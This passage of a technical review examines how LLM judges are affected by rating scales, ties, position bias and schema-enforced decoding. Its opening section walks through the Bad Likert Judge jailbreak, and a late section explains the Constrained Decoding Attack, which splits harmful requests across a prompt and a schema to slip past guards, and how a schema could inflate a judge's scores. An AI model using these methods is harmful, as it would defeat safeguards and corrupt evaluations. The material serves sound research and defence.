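The best-known jailbreak of this kind, *Bad Likert Judge*, gives the model the role of a judge. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published this multi-turn attack at the end of December 2024. The attacker first asks the model to rate how harmful other models' answers are, and supplies a short Likert scale describing each level. The attacker then asks for sample answers that would earn each score. The sample for the highest score may contain the harmful material. If it is too vague, one or two requests for more detail often improve it.

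Unit 42 reasons that a model that can grade harmful text must have learned what such text looks like, and that an indirect request can draw on this knowledge without triggering a refusal. The researchers tested six leading, unnamed models on 1,440 cases in eight categories. Seven categories covered harmful content, such as harassment, weapons and malware, and the eighth was disclosure of the system prompt, the operator's confidential instructions to the model. As a baseline, they sent the same requests directly. A separate judge model decided whether each answer was harmful enough to count, and agreed with human labels 85% of the time on a test set.

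The article gives the average gain as more than 60% in its summary but over 75 percentage points in its results section. SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak uses models’ evaluation skills against them* repeats the first figure, and Techopedia's *‘Bad Likert Judge’ AI Jailbreak Tricks Popular Chatbots* repeats the second. The article's results for individual models largely resolve the conflict. Across the seven categories of harmful content, the success rate averages about 12% for direct requests and 75% for Bad Likert Judge, a gain of about 63 points. The figure of 75 therefore seems to be the attack's success rate rather than the gain.

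Success rates varied widely around the average. Direct requests almost always failed on most of the models, but they succeeded 59.4% of the time on Model 6, where the attack raised the rate to 87.6%. Model 5 was the most resistant, with the attack succeeding in more than 75% of hate and harassment cases but less than 40% of cases in most other categories. The attack raised the rate of system prompt disclosure from zero to 100% on Model 1, but the rate stayed at zero on the other five models. Asking for examples may have helped so little with disclosure because a model can invent an example of harassment from general knowledge, but a leaked system prompt has to be the real one.

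These results don't show how much the Likert scale contributes, because the attack also used a judging role and several turns, while the baseline was a single direct request. Unit 42's January 2025 follow-up, *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, suggests that the later turns matter. The DeepSeek model first gave only general information about malware, then provided usable detail after further requests. The follow-up reports individual conversations but no success rates.

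Content filters, separate classifiers that check the prompt and the answer, stopped most of the attacks. Unit 42 reports an average reduction of 89.2 percentage points with every available filter at its strongest setting. That can't be right as stated, because no model's average success rate was above 87.6% before filtering. If the figure is a relative reduction, about 8% of attempts still succeeded. Filters did much less in *The Trojan Example*, where adding Llama Guard 3 or OpenAI's moderation service lowered success by at most 6 percentage points. Those filters checked only the prompt, and the attacker could revise a blocked prompt. Unit 42 also filtered the answers, where harmful text is harder to disguise.

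In the Bad Likert Judge attack, the "judge" is the model under attack, and the attacker wants its harmful sample text, not its scores. Some readers wrongly infer from the name that the attack makes a judge give inflated scores. A separate model assessed the answers in the study, and nobody tried to influence it. Unit 42 notes that the attack's scale is unrelated to the assessor's scale.

### What carries over to judges

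An operator can leave a judge with no way to refuse, just as a jailbreak does. If the template allows only a digit from 1 to 5, the judge can't report that an essay is blank, in the wrong language or full of instructions to the grader. It has to give a mark anyway, and nobody reading the marks will know there was a problem.

Form-filling also carries over to judges, which may be especially easy to confuse this way. A jailbreak has to make a dangerous request look like routine paperwork, whereas a judge's job is already to fill in a form. If an essay ends with an unfinished marking form, the judge may complete that form instead of the school's, since the two can look almost the same.

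A required format can block a trained refusal by excluding its stock opening, but low scores have no such opening. A demand for JSON, for example, rules out a plain-text apology but still allows either a 2 or a 5. To raise a score directly, the format must also favour high values, for instance by supplying the digit or allowing only high ones.

The success rates of these jailbreaks are therefore weak evidence about how easily a judge's scores can be changed. A rate of 97% on GPT-4o measures how often the model gave up a trained refusal, not how often it would change a 2 to a 5, so researchers who adapted these methods to paper review had to measure the effect on scores separately. The defences may not transfer to judges either. Qi and colleagues trained a model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, but did not train it to return to a score of 2 after an opening full of praise.

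## Choosing a rating scale

The operator has to choose an answer format before the judge scores any essays. The usual choices are a binary verdict such as pass or fail, a Likert scale, a score from 0 to 100, and a comparison with another text. A poor choice can give texts of different quality the same score. It can also shift scores above or below what the texts deserve.

Bias and low resolution can occur separately. If the school's judge passes exactly the essays that deserve to pass, its verdicts aren't biased, but the school can't use them to decide which passing essay should win a prize. A judge that adds 10 points to every mark out of 100 inflates the scores but keeps its resolution, unless some marks reach the maximum.

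### Ties and effective levels

In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) measured how the format affects resolution. Three judge models each evaluated 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts in five formats. The responses came from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers by various language models. Three formats were pointwise: accept or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, and a score from 0 to 100. In the "anchored" format, the judge compared each response with one fixed response to the same prompt. In the "tournament" format, it compared every pair of responses to a prompt. The criteria were the same in every format, and the judges always gave their most likely verdict without reasoning first.

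The main measure is tie probability, the chance that two randomly chosen texts get the same score. If pᵢ is the share of texts that get score i, the tie probability T and the effective number of levels D₂ are

T = Σ pᵢ²  and  D₂ = 1/T

D₂ is the number of equally used scores that would produce the same number of ties. Suppose the school's judge marks from 0 to 100, but gives 40% of the essays an 80, 30% an 85, 20% a 70 and 10% a 60. Then T = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, and D₂ is about 3.3. The scale has 101 possible marks but separates the essays about as well as three or four equally used grades would.

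The table gives the range across the three judges. The last column shows how often the judge's top choice was also a top choice in the GPT-4 scores included with the collection. Choosing at random would match 35.7% of the time.

| Format | Tie probability | Effective levels (D₂) | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Top choice matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50.1–57.8% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48.1–50.5% |
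| 1 to 5 | 24.0–30.4% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48.3–58.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 10.1–14.3% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 53.7–61.6% |
| Anchored comparison | 25.9–36.5% | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 39.6–52.6% |
| Tournament | 3.6–7.2% | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 37.8–54.4% |

Gondara and colleagues describe the 0 to 100 scale as equivalent to 7 to 12 levels. The upper part of that range comes from a related measure that gives more weight to rarely used scores. By either measure, the scale has two to three times the resolution of a 1 to 5 scale, though it offers twenty times as many scores. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and between 75% and almost 100% of their scores were multiples of five. One judge gave 70% of the responses a score of 85, 75, 45 or 65.

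Ties matter most when an operator wants to pick the best of a few responses. With a binary verdict, more than three quarters of the prompts had several responses tied for the top score, so the choice among them was random. A finer scale helps less when the responses answer the same question, because they tend to be similar. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs.

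The common version of Kendall's tau, τ_b, can hide this problem. It measures how well two rankings agree, adjusting for ties. Suppose the correct order of three essays is a, b, c, and a binary judge passes a and b but fails c. The judge has ordered two of the three pairs correctly and tied the third. τ_a, the version without the adjustment for ties, is 2/3, while τ_b is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. A school that picks one of the passed essays at random will choose the best one only half the time. In the experiment, the binary format came first by τ_b for two of the three judges and second for the other, but it came last by τ_a for two of the three.

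These figures apply to judges that output only their most likely verdict. Gondara and colleagues note that using the expected score would make even a binary format almost continuous. An operator who can see the judge's probabilities may therefore not need a finer scale.

### Comparisons and slot bias

Comparing texts directly can recover distinctions that separate scores miss. In the GPT-5 experiment, the judge also compared the two responses in each pair, with ties allowed, and declared a tie in only 3.9% of pairs. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference labels favoured one response, the direct comparison chose that response 78.5% of the time. However, some of the pairs were deliberately easy, and the advantage of comparisons didn't always carry over to choosing the best of four responses with a limited number of judge calls.

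But comparisons bring a bias of their own. Slot bias is a judge's tendency to prefer a text because of its position in the prompt. Gondara and colleagues measured it by swapping the order of the two responses. Their judges could call response A much better (+2) or slightly better (+1), declare a tie (0), or favour response B to the same degrees (−1 and −2). If q is the judge's preference for a particular text and b is its preference for slot A, the verdicts in the two orders are

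v₁ = q + b  and  v₂ = −q + b

Here v₁ is the verdict with the text in slot A, and v₂ is the verdict with it in slot B. Moving the text flips the sign of q, the preference for the text, but not of b, the preference for the slot. Adding the equations therefore gives b = (v₁ + v₂)/2, and subtracting them gives q = (v₁ − v₂)/2. If a judge rates an essay much better in slot A but tied in slot B, then v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 0, so q and b are both 1, and half of the essay's apparent lead in the first verdict came from the slot.

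On 500 pairs per judge, two of the three judges had an average b of −0.33, a mild preference for slot B. The third, Nemotron, averaged +0.89, a preference for slot A. The calculation assumes the steps between verdicts are equal, which may not be true, but a simpler test gave a consistent result. When both slots contained the same response, the first two judges returned a tie at least 95.8% of the time, while Nemotron returned one only 42.3% of the time.

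The tournament shows how such a bias can affect selection. It compared each pair only once and always put the response listed earlier in slot A. In groups of four, Nemotron chose the first-listed response 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek chose the last-listed one 44.6% of the time, compared with 25% if position had no effect. As a result, the tournament agreed poorly with the reference scores, even though it had the highest resolution of the five formats. A school could avoid much of this problem by comparing every pair of essays in both orders, which would take twice as many comparisons.

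Pairwise comparisons may also be more sensitive than separate scores to irrelevant features. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that judges like but that don't make a response better. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of preferences based on separate scores. Some tasks can't use comparisons because there may be only one response (RAND, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*). The better of two responses may still deserve to fail, so a school with a fixed pass mark needs scores.

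### Did the format matter after training?

Gondara and colleagues next asked whether the choice of format affects models trained on the selected responses. They used one judge's scores to pick the best response to each prompt, breaking ties at random, and then kept the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on each selection and on comparison sets that included random selections and the full collection. Three training runs per set produced 66 models. On 300 new prompts, four other judge models then compared the trained models' answers with strong reference answers.

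Selection by a judge often beat random selection. For example, selecting 50% with the 1 to 5 format raised the win rate by 5 to 11 percentage points, depending on the evaluating judge. But no format beat another according to more than one of the four judges.

The formats may still differ, because the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 3 to 5 percentage points in win rate. Models trained on binary selections scored below those trained on 1 to 5 selections in all 12 comparisons, and below those trained on 0 to 100 selections in 11 of 12. This suggests a real difference, but the comparisons aren't independent, because the same trained models appear in several of them.

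Many different selections may also have been good enough. At the 10% level, the selections from two formats shared on average only 2% of their combined examples, yet the resulting models performed about equally well. Random tie-breaking does little harm if the tied responses are all useful for training, but it would matter much more if it decided which pupil won a prize.

### Shifts in ratings and verdicts

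*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) focused on shifts in scores. The researchers created 120 judge designs by combining ten reasoning models with four rating scales and three levels of prompt detail. Each design rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. The researchers converted all scores to a scale from 1 to 7 and compared them with the average ratings of 10 or 15 people per sentence.

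Most designs came close to the human average, and the average rating differed from it by only 0.11 points. Individual ratings were off by about half a point, but errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the average. Changing only the scale shifted a judge's average by up to 0.93 points, but that maximum came from rating toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3. Without that scale, the largest shift in toxicity ratings was 0.29 points.

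The bias probably arises because a judge using the −3 to 3 scale may give a harmless sentence a 0, meaning that it isn't toxic. When scores are converted to the 1 to 7 scale, that 0 becomes a 4, which the human raters' instructions defined as moderately toxic. The sentiment results support this explanation. Zero is a natural score for neutral sentiment, and on that task the −3 to 3 scale was no more biased than the 1 to 7 scale. Prompts that explained what each score meant also reduced the bias.

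A higher score can count against a text, so an auditor looking for inflation has to check which end of the scale is good. Here the judges rated sentences as more toxic than people did, so the scale made them too harsh. The study gives no sign that fine scales inflate scores, since the average size of the bias was 0.10 points on the 1 to 7 scale and 0.09 on the 0 to 100 scale.

For a second task, the researchers built 60 designs from the same ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. The judges saw 600 difficult questions with the correct answers and decided whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were right. They were 96.5% accurate on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. A judge that makes ten errors and accepts a wrong answer in eight of them has a leniency of 80%, however many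 verdicts it gets right.

Leniency, the share of errors that were wrong acceptances, fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompts to 52.4% with the longest. But total errors rose from 406 to 475 out of 12,000 verdicts at each level of detail. Wrong acceptances fell from about 330 to 249, while wrong rejections rose from about 76 to 226. The longest prompts also told judges to reject an answer for a single critical error, even if the final result looked plausible, so this stricter rule may have had more effect than the added detail.

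Switching models changed leniency even more, from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini may have been lenient because another Gemini model wrote the answers. The results are also partly circular. When at least 90% of the designs gave an answer the same verdict, that verdict counted as correct, so an error that nearly all judges shared would go unnoticed.

All 180 designs returned their scores or verdicts as JSON, so the study can't show whether JSON makes judges more generous than free text does.

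### Whether the format or the model matters more

The two studies measure different things, so their findings can differ without conflicting. Gondara and colleagues attribute 97% of the variation in tie probability, which measures resolution, to the format and 0.4% to the judge model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the model is the main source of variation in average bias and leniency, which measure shifts in scores. A judge that gives every essay a 3 has the same average as one that gives equal numbers of 1s and 5s, but their tie probabilities are 100% and 50%.

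The format dominates partly because a binary verdict allows only two scores, which produces ties at least half the time whichever model is judging. Agreement with the reference depended more on the judge, which accounted for 22% to 50% of the variation, mostly because Nemotron performed poorly. With only the other two judges, the judge's share fell below 1%. When two judges are similarly capable, the format can therefore also affect accuracy more than the choice of judge does.

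Although the choice of model usually affects bias more than the choice of scale, changing the scale had the larger average effect across the two rating tasks, moving the bias by 0.13 points compared with 0.11 for the model. The −3 to 3 scale accounts for this. Without it, the average effect of changing the scale in the toxicity task fell from 0.19 to 0.07 points, compared with 0.15 for the model. Changing the model also reversed the direction of the bias in 83% of comparisons, whereas changing the scale did so in 40% for sentiment and 53% for toxicity. Each model tended to rate either too high or too low across both tasks.

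Any such ranking of causes depends on the options the researchers tested. Differences between models have more room to appear among ten models than among three, and format effects have more room to appear across formats ranging from binary verdicts to tournaments than across four numerical scales. Operators can still decide what to change based on the problem they see. A school whose judge passes too many weak essays should examine the model and the criteria, since a 0 to 100 scale won't by itself make the judge stricter. If too many essays are tied because the format allows only pass or fail, switching models will hardly help.

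### The case for a 0 to 5 scale

Neither study settles which numerical range is best. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (npj Artificial Intelligence, 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, with tasks ranging from sentence similarity to open-ended conversation.

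An intraclass correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree, and equals 1 when they are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if a judge scores every text a point too high. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10.

The advantage of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 is small and doesn't hold on every benchmark. The 0 to 10 scale did best on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, and the 0 to 100 scale did best on sentence similarity. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so these exceptions are uncertain too. More importantly, raters could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the study compared numerical ranges, not numbers of levels. It doesn't show that a judge restricted to six whole numbers would agree best with people.

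*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for models' use of long-term memories, compared scales with 5 to 10 points on 30 samples. Three judges gave exactly the same score in 40% of cases on the 5-point scale and 13.3% on the 10-point scale. But judges are less likely to match exactly when they have more options. Adjusted for scale length, the spread between judges rose only from 0.073 to 0.088. Short scales may be more consistent, but the exact-agreement rates overstate the difference.

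The numbers themselves also affect the judgment. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, then converted the scores back by subtracting them from 6. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same converted score either way. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal reduced agreement by more than 2 percentage points in 30 of the 35 combinations, compared with repeating the original prompt. Gemma-4-31B gave the same score to 97.7% of summaries when it repeated the task, but to only 80.8% after reversal.

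The repeated run matters because ordinary variation can be large. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled each rating ten times and found that at least one in five differed from the most common score. Kim and colleagues show that reversing the numbers has an effect beyond such variation, but their agreement measure doesn't show whether the scores became more generous. A judge that tends to write 4 would be generous on the usual scale and harsh on the reversed one. Averaging the scores from the two directions raised agreement with individual human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, mostly by a small amount. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which the prompt lists the scores can shift individual scores and change which text ranks first.

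### The dispute over forced choice

Researchers also disagree about whether a judge should be allowed to declare a tie. Forcing a choice might reveal a preference that a tie would hide, or it might create one where none exists.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, found that forbidding ties can create a preference. They tested nine open-weight models on résumés that differed only in a short section of additional information, which hinted at the applicant's ethnic background. When the prompt forbade ties, the models strongly favoured whichever résumé came first, and in one comparison they chose one group only 39% as often as Anglo applicants. This apparently severe discrimination disappeared when the prompt allowed ties, and seven of the nine models then tied at least 94% of pairs. The tie option could have hidden a slight prejudice, but when the models scored résumés separately, the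 scores also differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

The GPT-5 experiment seems to support the opposite view, since its comparisons turned most ties into correct choices. The texts probably explain the difference. Chen and Xiao held the applicants' qualifications constant, so the judge had no relevant reason to prefer either one. The GPT-5 pairs often differed in quality, and the judge's accuracy rose from 66.3% for small differences to 94.1% for large ones. So a choice between two essays is more informative when one is clearly better. If the judge's choice changes when the essays swap places, the school should treat the pair as a tie.

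The same argument appears in research that surveys models about their own values. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found nearly random answers to closed questions after correcting for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues, by contrast, found stronger cultural patterns when models could answer freely. These results suggest that closed options can hide a pattern as well as create one, but the models weren't judging text, so the results don't show how a judge will mark essays.

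Judges may not use a neutral verdict when they should, even if the scale allows one. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that judges use neutral verdicts too rarely when a claim has evidence both for and against it. A judge may be confident in such a case, so telling it to abstain only when unsure won't solve the problem.

The operator must also decide how to count neutral verdicts. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on other models' use of software tools, compared a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 with a binary version that counted every 0.5 as correct. GPT-5.4 had used 0.5 in 28.2% of its verdicts, and its measured accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points in the binary version. The binary ranking of the judges had almost no correlation with the original ranking. The judges did not repeat their evaluations, so the conversion caused the whole change.

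Forced choice can shift scores even when a judge and human raters hold the same views. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates the answers that a rater finds reasonable from the one that the rater picks. Suppose that, for both the human raters and the judge, only "pass" is reasonable in 30% of an essay's ratings, only "fail" in another 30%, and both in the remaining 40%. Human raters who choose "fail" in three quarters of the cases where both are reasonable will pass the essay 40% of the time, while a judge that chooses "pass" in three quarters of those cases will pass it 60% of the time.

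Picking a judge by its agreement with forced human choices can mislead an operator. When Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models on toxic comments, this usual method led them to a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they chose by accounting for comments with more than one reasonable answer. They suggest letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. A simpler alternative is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" would be reasonable.

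## Enforcing the answer format with a schema

A school that wants marks from 1 to 5 can request them in the prompt or enforce them with a response schema. Enforcement prevents almost all parsing failures, but it works by changing the probabilities from which the software picks the mark. The judge may also follow the schema's field names and descriptions as if they were part of the prompt.

### Where the blocked probability goes

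Constrained decoding works one token at a time. At each step, the software checks the reply so far against the schema to see which tokens may come next, and discards the others (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, *JSONSchemaBench*, 2025).

After the discarding, the probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the software scales them up. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability is

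p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over the allowed tokens) if t is allowed, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a bad scan has made most of an essay illegible, and the judge would probably answer "cannot rate" if the schema allowed it. The numbers below are invented, and "cannot rate" is assumed to be a single token for simplicity.

| Answer | Judge's own probability | With only digits allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot rate | 0.60 | 0 |
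| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The digits' probabilities add up to 0.40, so each is divided by 0.40. The most likely answer is now a 4, and only that 4 is recorded. The expected score is 3.875, a good mark for an essay the judge could hardly read.

The direction of the shift depends on how the model divided the remaining 40%. If the probabilities were reversed, with 0.12 for a 1 and 0.18 for a 2, the same schema would produce a 2 and an expected score of 2.125. Blocking an answer therefore inflates scores only when the judge favors high digits in cases where its most likely answer isn't a digit. These leftover probabilities may have little to do with the essay.

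Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that blocking can't reduce a model's chance of giving the correct answer, under certain conditions. Let Zₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t on the way to the correct answer. Then

P_blocked(correct) = P(correct) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so the division cannot lower the probability. The proof requires that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer be the same in both cases, and that the schema permit the correct answer.

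The illegible essay shows both the guarantee and its limits. If the essay really deserves a 2, blocking raises the probability of a 2 from 0.03 to 0.075, as the theorem guarantees. But it also raises the probability of a 4 from 0.18 to 0.45. The theorem covers only the chance of an exactly correct answer, so overly generous scores can become more likely too. And if "cannot rate" is the correct answer, its probability falls from 0.60 to zero, because the schema doesn't permit it.

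### Blocking one step at a time

Enforcing a schema also distorts answers that are several tokens long. The software checks only whether each token can still lead to a valid reply, not how likely the model is to finish that reply in a valid way.

Suppose the schema permits two verdicts, "mostly sound" and "poorly argued". The judge gives "mostly" a probability of 0.6 as the first word, but most of that comes from "mostly off-topic", which the schema doesn't permit. After "mostly", it gives "sound" only 0.1. It gives "poorly" a probability of 0.4 as the first word, and then gives "argued" 0.9. Without the schema, the judge would write "mostly sound" with a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "poorly argued" with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

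Constrained decoding allows both "mostly" and "poorly" as the first word, so the judge outputs "mostly" 60% of the time. After "mostly", the only word allowed is "sound". The judge therefore rates the essay "mostly sound" 60% of the time and "poorly argued" 40% of the time.

The alternative is conditioning, which means taking the judge's own probabilities for complete replies, keeping the valid ones and scaling those up. This gives "mostly sound" a probability of 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or about 14%. In general, for a valid reply s,

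P_blocked(s) = P(s) / (Z₁(s) × Z₂(s) × …)  and  P(s | valid) = P(s) / P(valid)

Conditioning divides the probability of every valid reply by the same number, which preserves the model's original proportions. Blocking divides each reply's probability by that reply's own product. The product is 0.1 for "mostly sound" and 0.9 for "poorly argued", so blocking multiplies the first probability by 10 and the second by only about 1.1, even though the judge gave "mostly sound" a low probability. If the wordings were reversed, the harsh verdict would get the larger boost.

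*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) gives a real example from programming, in which a model had to complete a line of code that computes the rank of a matrix. The model's most probable function, `matrix_rank`, no longer existed in the required version of the software library. Its second choice, which was correct, had a probability of 19.21%, and an unrelated function called `matrix_power` had 0.20%. Under constrained decoding, the correct function rose slightly to 20.12%, while `matrix_power` rose to 57.70%. The model had chosen the token "matrix" because "rank" was likely to follow, and when the software blocked "rank", it could not go back and replace "matrix". This result is consistent with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, since the correct answer became more likely.

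Researchers have found ways to reduce the distortion. *AdapTrack* lets the software go back and change earlier tokens when most of the model's preferred continuations turn out to be invalid. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, train a small program to estimate how likely the model is to complete a valid reply after each candidate token. By a standard measure, this brought the output about four to five times closer to the conditional distribution than ordinary blocking did, and generation took at most 25% longer.

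Most judges don't need such methods, because blocking and conditioning give the same result when the answer is one token and everything around it is fixed. The safest labels are therefore single digits, or words that each start with a different token. Even digits can fail if the judge uses the wrong scale. A judge that would have answered "10" on a 1 to 5 scale may write "1" first, and the schema then ends the answer there, so the score is recorded as 1.

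Scores from 0 to 100 usually take several tokens, which can also defeat the expected-score method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a test of this on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The calculation treated each score as one token, but the judge wrote its scores digit by digit, so it read a coherence score of 85 as 8. The study's minimum threshold would have rejected every response without an error message. The researchers switched to schema enforcement, which fixed the problem, but the judge then returned round numbers.

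### Descriptions and field names as a second prompt

A response schema can attach a description to each field. The judge may treat these descriptions as instructions, even though programmers tend to think of them as documentation. If the school changes its prompt template so that a 5 requires two sources, but forgets to update an old schema description that requires only one, the judge will have two conflicting definitions of a 5.

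In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) tested such conflicts on ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models sorted 48 short workplace messages into four categories according to the order of their arguments, such as a conclusion followed by a reason. The categories had invented names such as "tomil" and "varek", so the models had to rely on the definitions. Lin placed the definitions in the system prompt or the schema. In one condition, the system prompt gave the correct definitions, but the schema swapped them among the categories. Lin ran each condition five times.

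The table shows accuracy in percent for configurations without extended reasoning. Lin reported results with an added reasoning field only for models that had room to improve.

| Model | Definitions in system prompt | Definitions in schema | Correct in prompt, wrong in schema | In schema, with a reasoning field before the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6 | 77.1 | 86.7 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 93.8 | 100 |
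| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 73.3 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 7.1 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8 | 82.9 | 65.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 100 | 93.3 | – |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 7.1% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have followed the schema's wrong definitions in most cases rather than simply being confused. GPT-5.5 scored perfectly wherever the definitions were placed. This makes its fall to 73.3% more worrying, because ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 followed the prompt and made less use of definitions in the schema. Newer or stronger models weren't consistently safer.

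The reasoning field raised accuracy by about 15 to 24 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 17.5 points even with extended reasoning switched on, so the field helped in a way that the model's own reasoning hadn't. With 48 items, each item is worth about two points, and repeating the same items doesn't enlarge the sample, but the drops for Haiku and GPT-5.5 are too large for this to matter much. However, Lin's task was to classify messages that each had one correct answer, not to grade quality. The experiment therefore makes it likely that a stale description can shift a judge's scores, but it doesn't show by how much.

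Field names can also affect a model's answers, because in constrained decoding the name enters the reply before the value and influences it like any other earlier text. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) gave seven small open models maths problems and changed only the name of the field for their working. The neutral name was "steps", and the alternative was an instruction to solve the problem step by step. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the longer name raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 7.8 percentage points and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 12.1. When the prompt and the field name both contained the instruction, the Llama model's accuracy was 8 points higher than when both were neutral.

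A judge's schema could have a similar effect on scores. A "strengths" field immediately before the score makes the judge write praise first, while an "errors" field makes it write criticism. Le didn't test anything like this, but an auditor can easily do so by renaming the field and judging the same essays again.

### The Constrained Decoding Attack

These effects could all arise by accident, but someone can also use a schema to attack a model deliberately. In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the Constrained Decoding Attack, a jailbreak that uses the control plane, meaning the rules that restrict the reply. Safety filters mostly examine the data plane, meaning the prompt and the reply.

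The attack has two stages. First, the attacker submits a schema that requires one field to contain a harmful request, or the beginning of an answer to it. Constrained decoding makes the model produce that text, whatever probability the model assigns to it. Second, the schema provides a free-text field, where the model tends to continue what it appears to have already begun. Prefilling works on the same principle, but here the attacker needs only permission to submit a schema.

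The simpler version puts the harmful text openly in the schema, where a filter that reads schemas can find it. The more elaborate version splits the request between the prompt and the schema so that each looks harmless by itself. Across five standard sets of harmful requests, the split version succeeded 94.3% to 99.5% of the time on then-leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. By comparison, GPT-4o complied with only 1.1% of harmful requests made directly. Even when a guard checked the prompt and schema together, the split version succeeded 75.8% of the time.

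No published study appears to have tested this attack on a judge. Zhang and colleagues measured how often models produced harmful content, and as with other jailbreaks, that rate can't be converted into a change in a judge's scores.

The crudest way to manipulate a judge is to edit the schema so that it permits only 4 and 5. The rule for blocked tokens is enough to calculate the effect, without an experiment. In the example of the illegible essay, a 4 would have a probability of 0.60 and a 5 would have 0.40, for an expected score of 4.4. The result would be the same however well the judge resists manipulation in the essay itself.

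A subtler edit would leave all five scores available but require a fixed sentence of praise in the reasons field. The judge would then choose a score after a favourable assessment it hadn't made. Judges' scores depend on the text that precedes them, so this would probably raise some scores, but the size of the effect is unknown. A strong judge might detect the mismatch between the praise and the essay.

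A customer who supplies the schema can make either edit, which pupils normally can't. Zhang and colleagues point out that in agent systems, where models work through chains of software tools, another component often supplies the schema automatically. An operator may not know who wrote it.

### The dispute over whether required formats hurt performance

Even a well-written schema might make a judge less accurate. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started a long dispute by reporting that format requirements substantially reduced models' reasoning ability. They compared free-text answers with answers from models told to use formats such as JSON, and with answers produced in JSON mode. They also had models answer freely and then convert the answer to the required format.

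JSON mode usually did worst on the reasoning tasks. In one task, which required joining the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON-mode replies all put the answer before the reasoning, so the model answered without first working through the problem. But on classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat free text. Tam and colleagues suspect that restricting the possible answers prevented some mistakes.

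Kurt objected in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts weren't comparable. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" without saying what the tool was or mentioning JSON. Kurt repeated three tasks with Llama 3 8B, using prompts that described the required record. Accuracy was 78% with enforcement and 77% without it on GSM8K, 77% and 73% on last letters, and 44% and 41% on a task about tracking objects that change hands.

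Kurt also showed that measured accuracy depended heavily on the parser. Tam and colleagues had used a second language model to extract the answers. On the same set of their recorded replies to the last-letter task, accuracy was 35% with a strict pattern-matching rule, 57% with their language-model parser and 61% with a more flexible set of rules.

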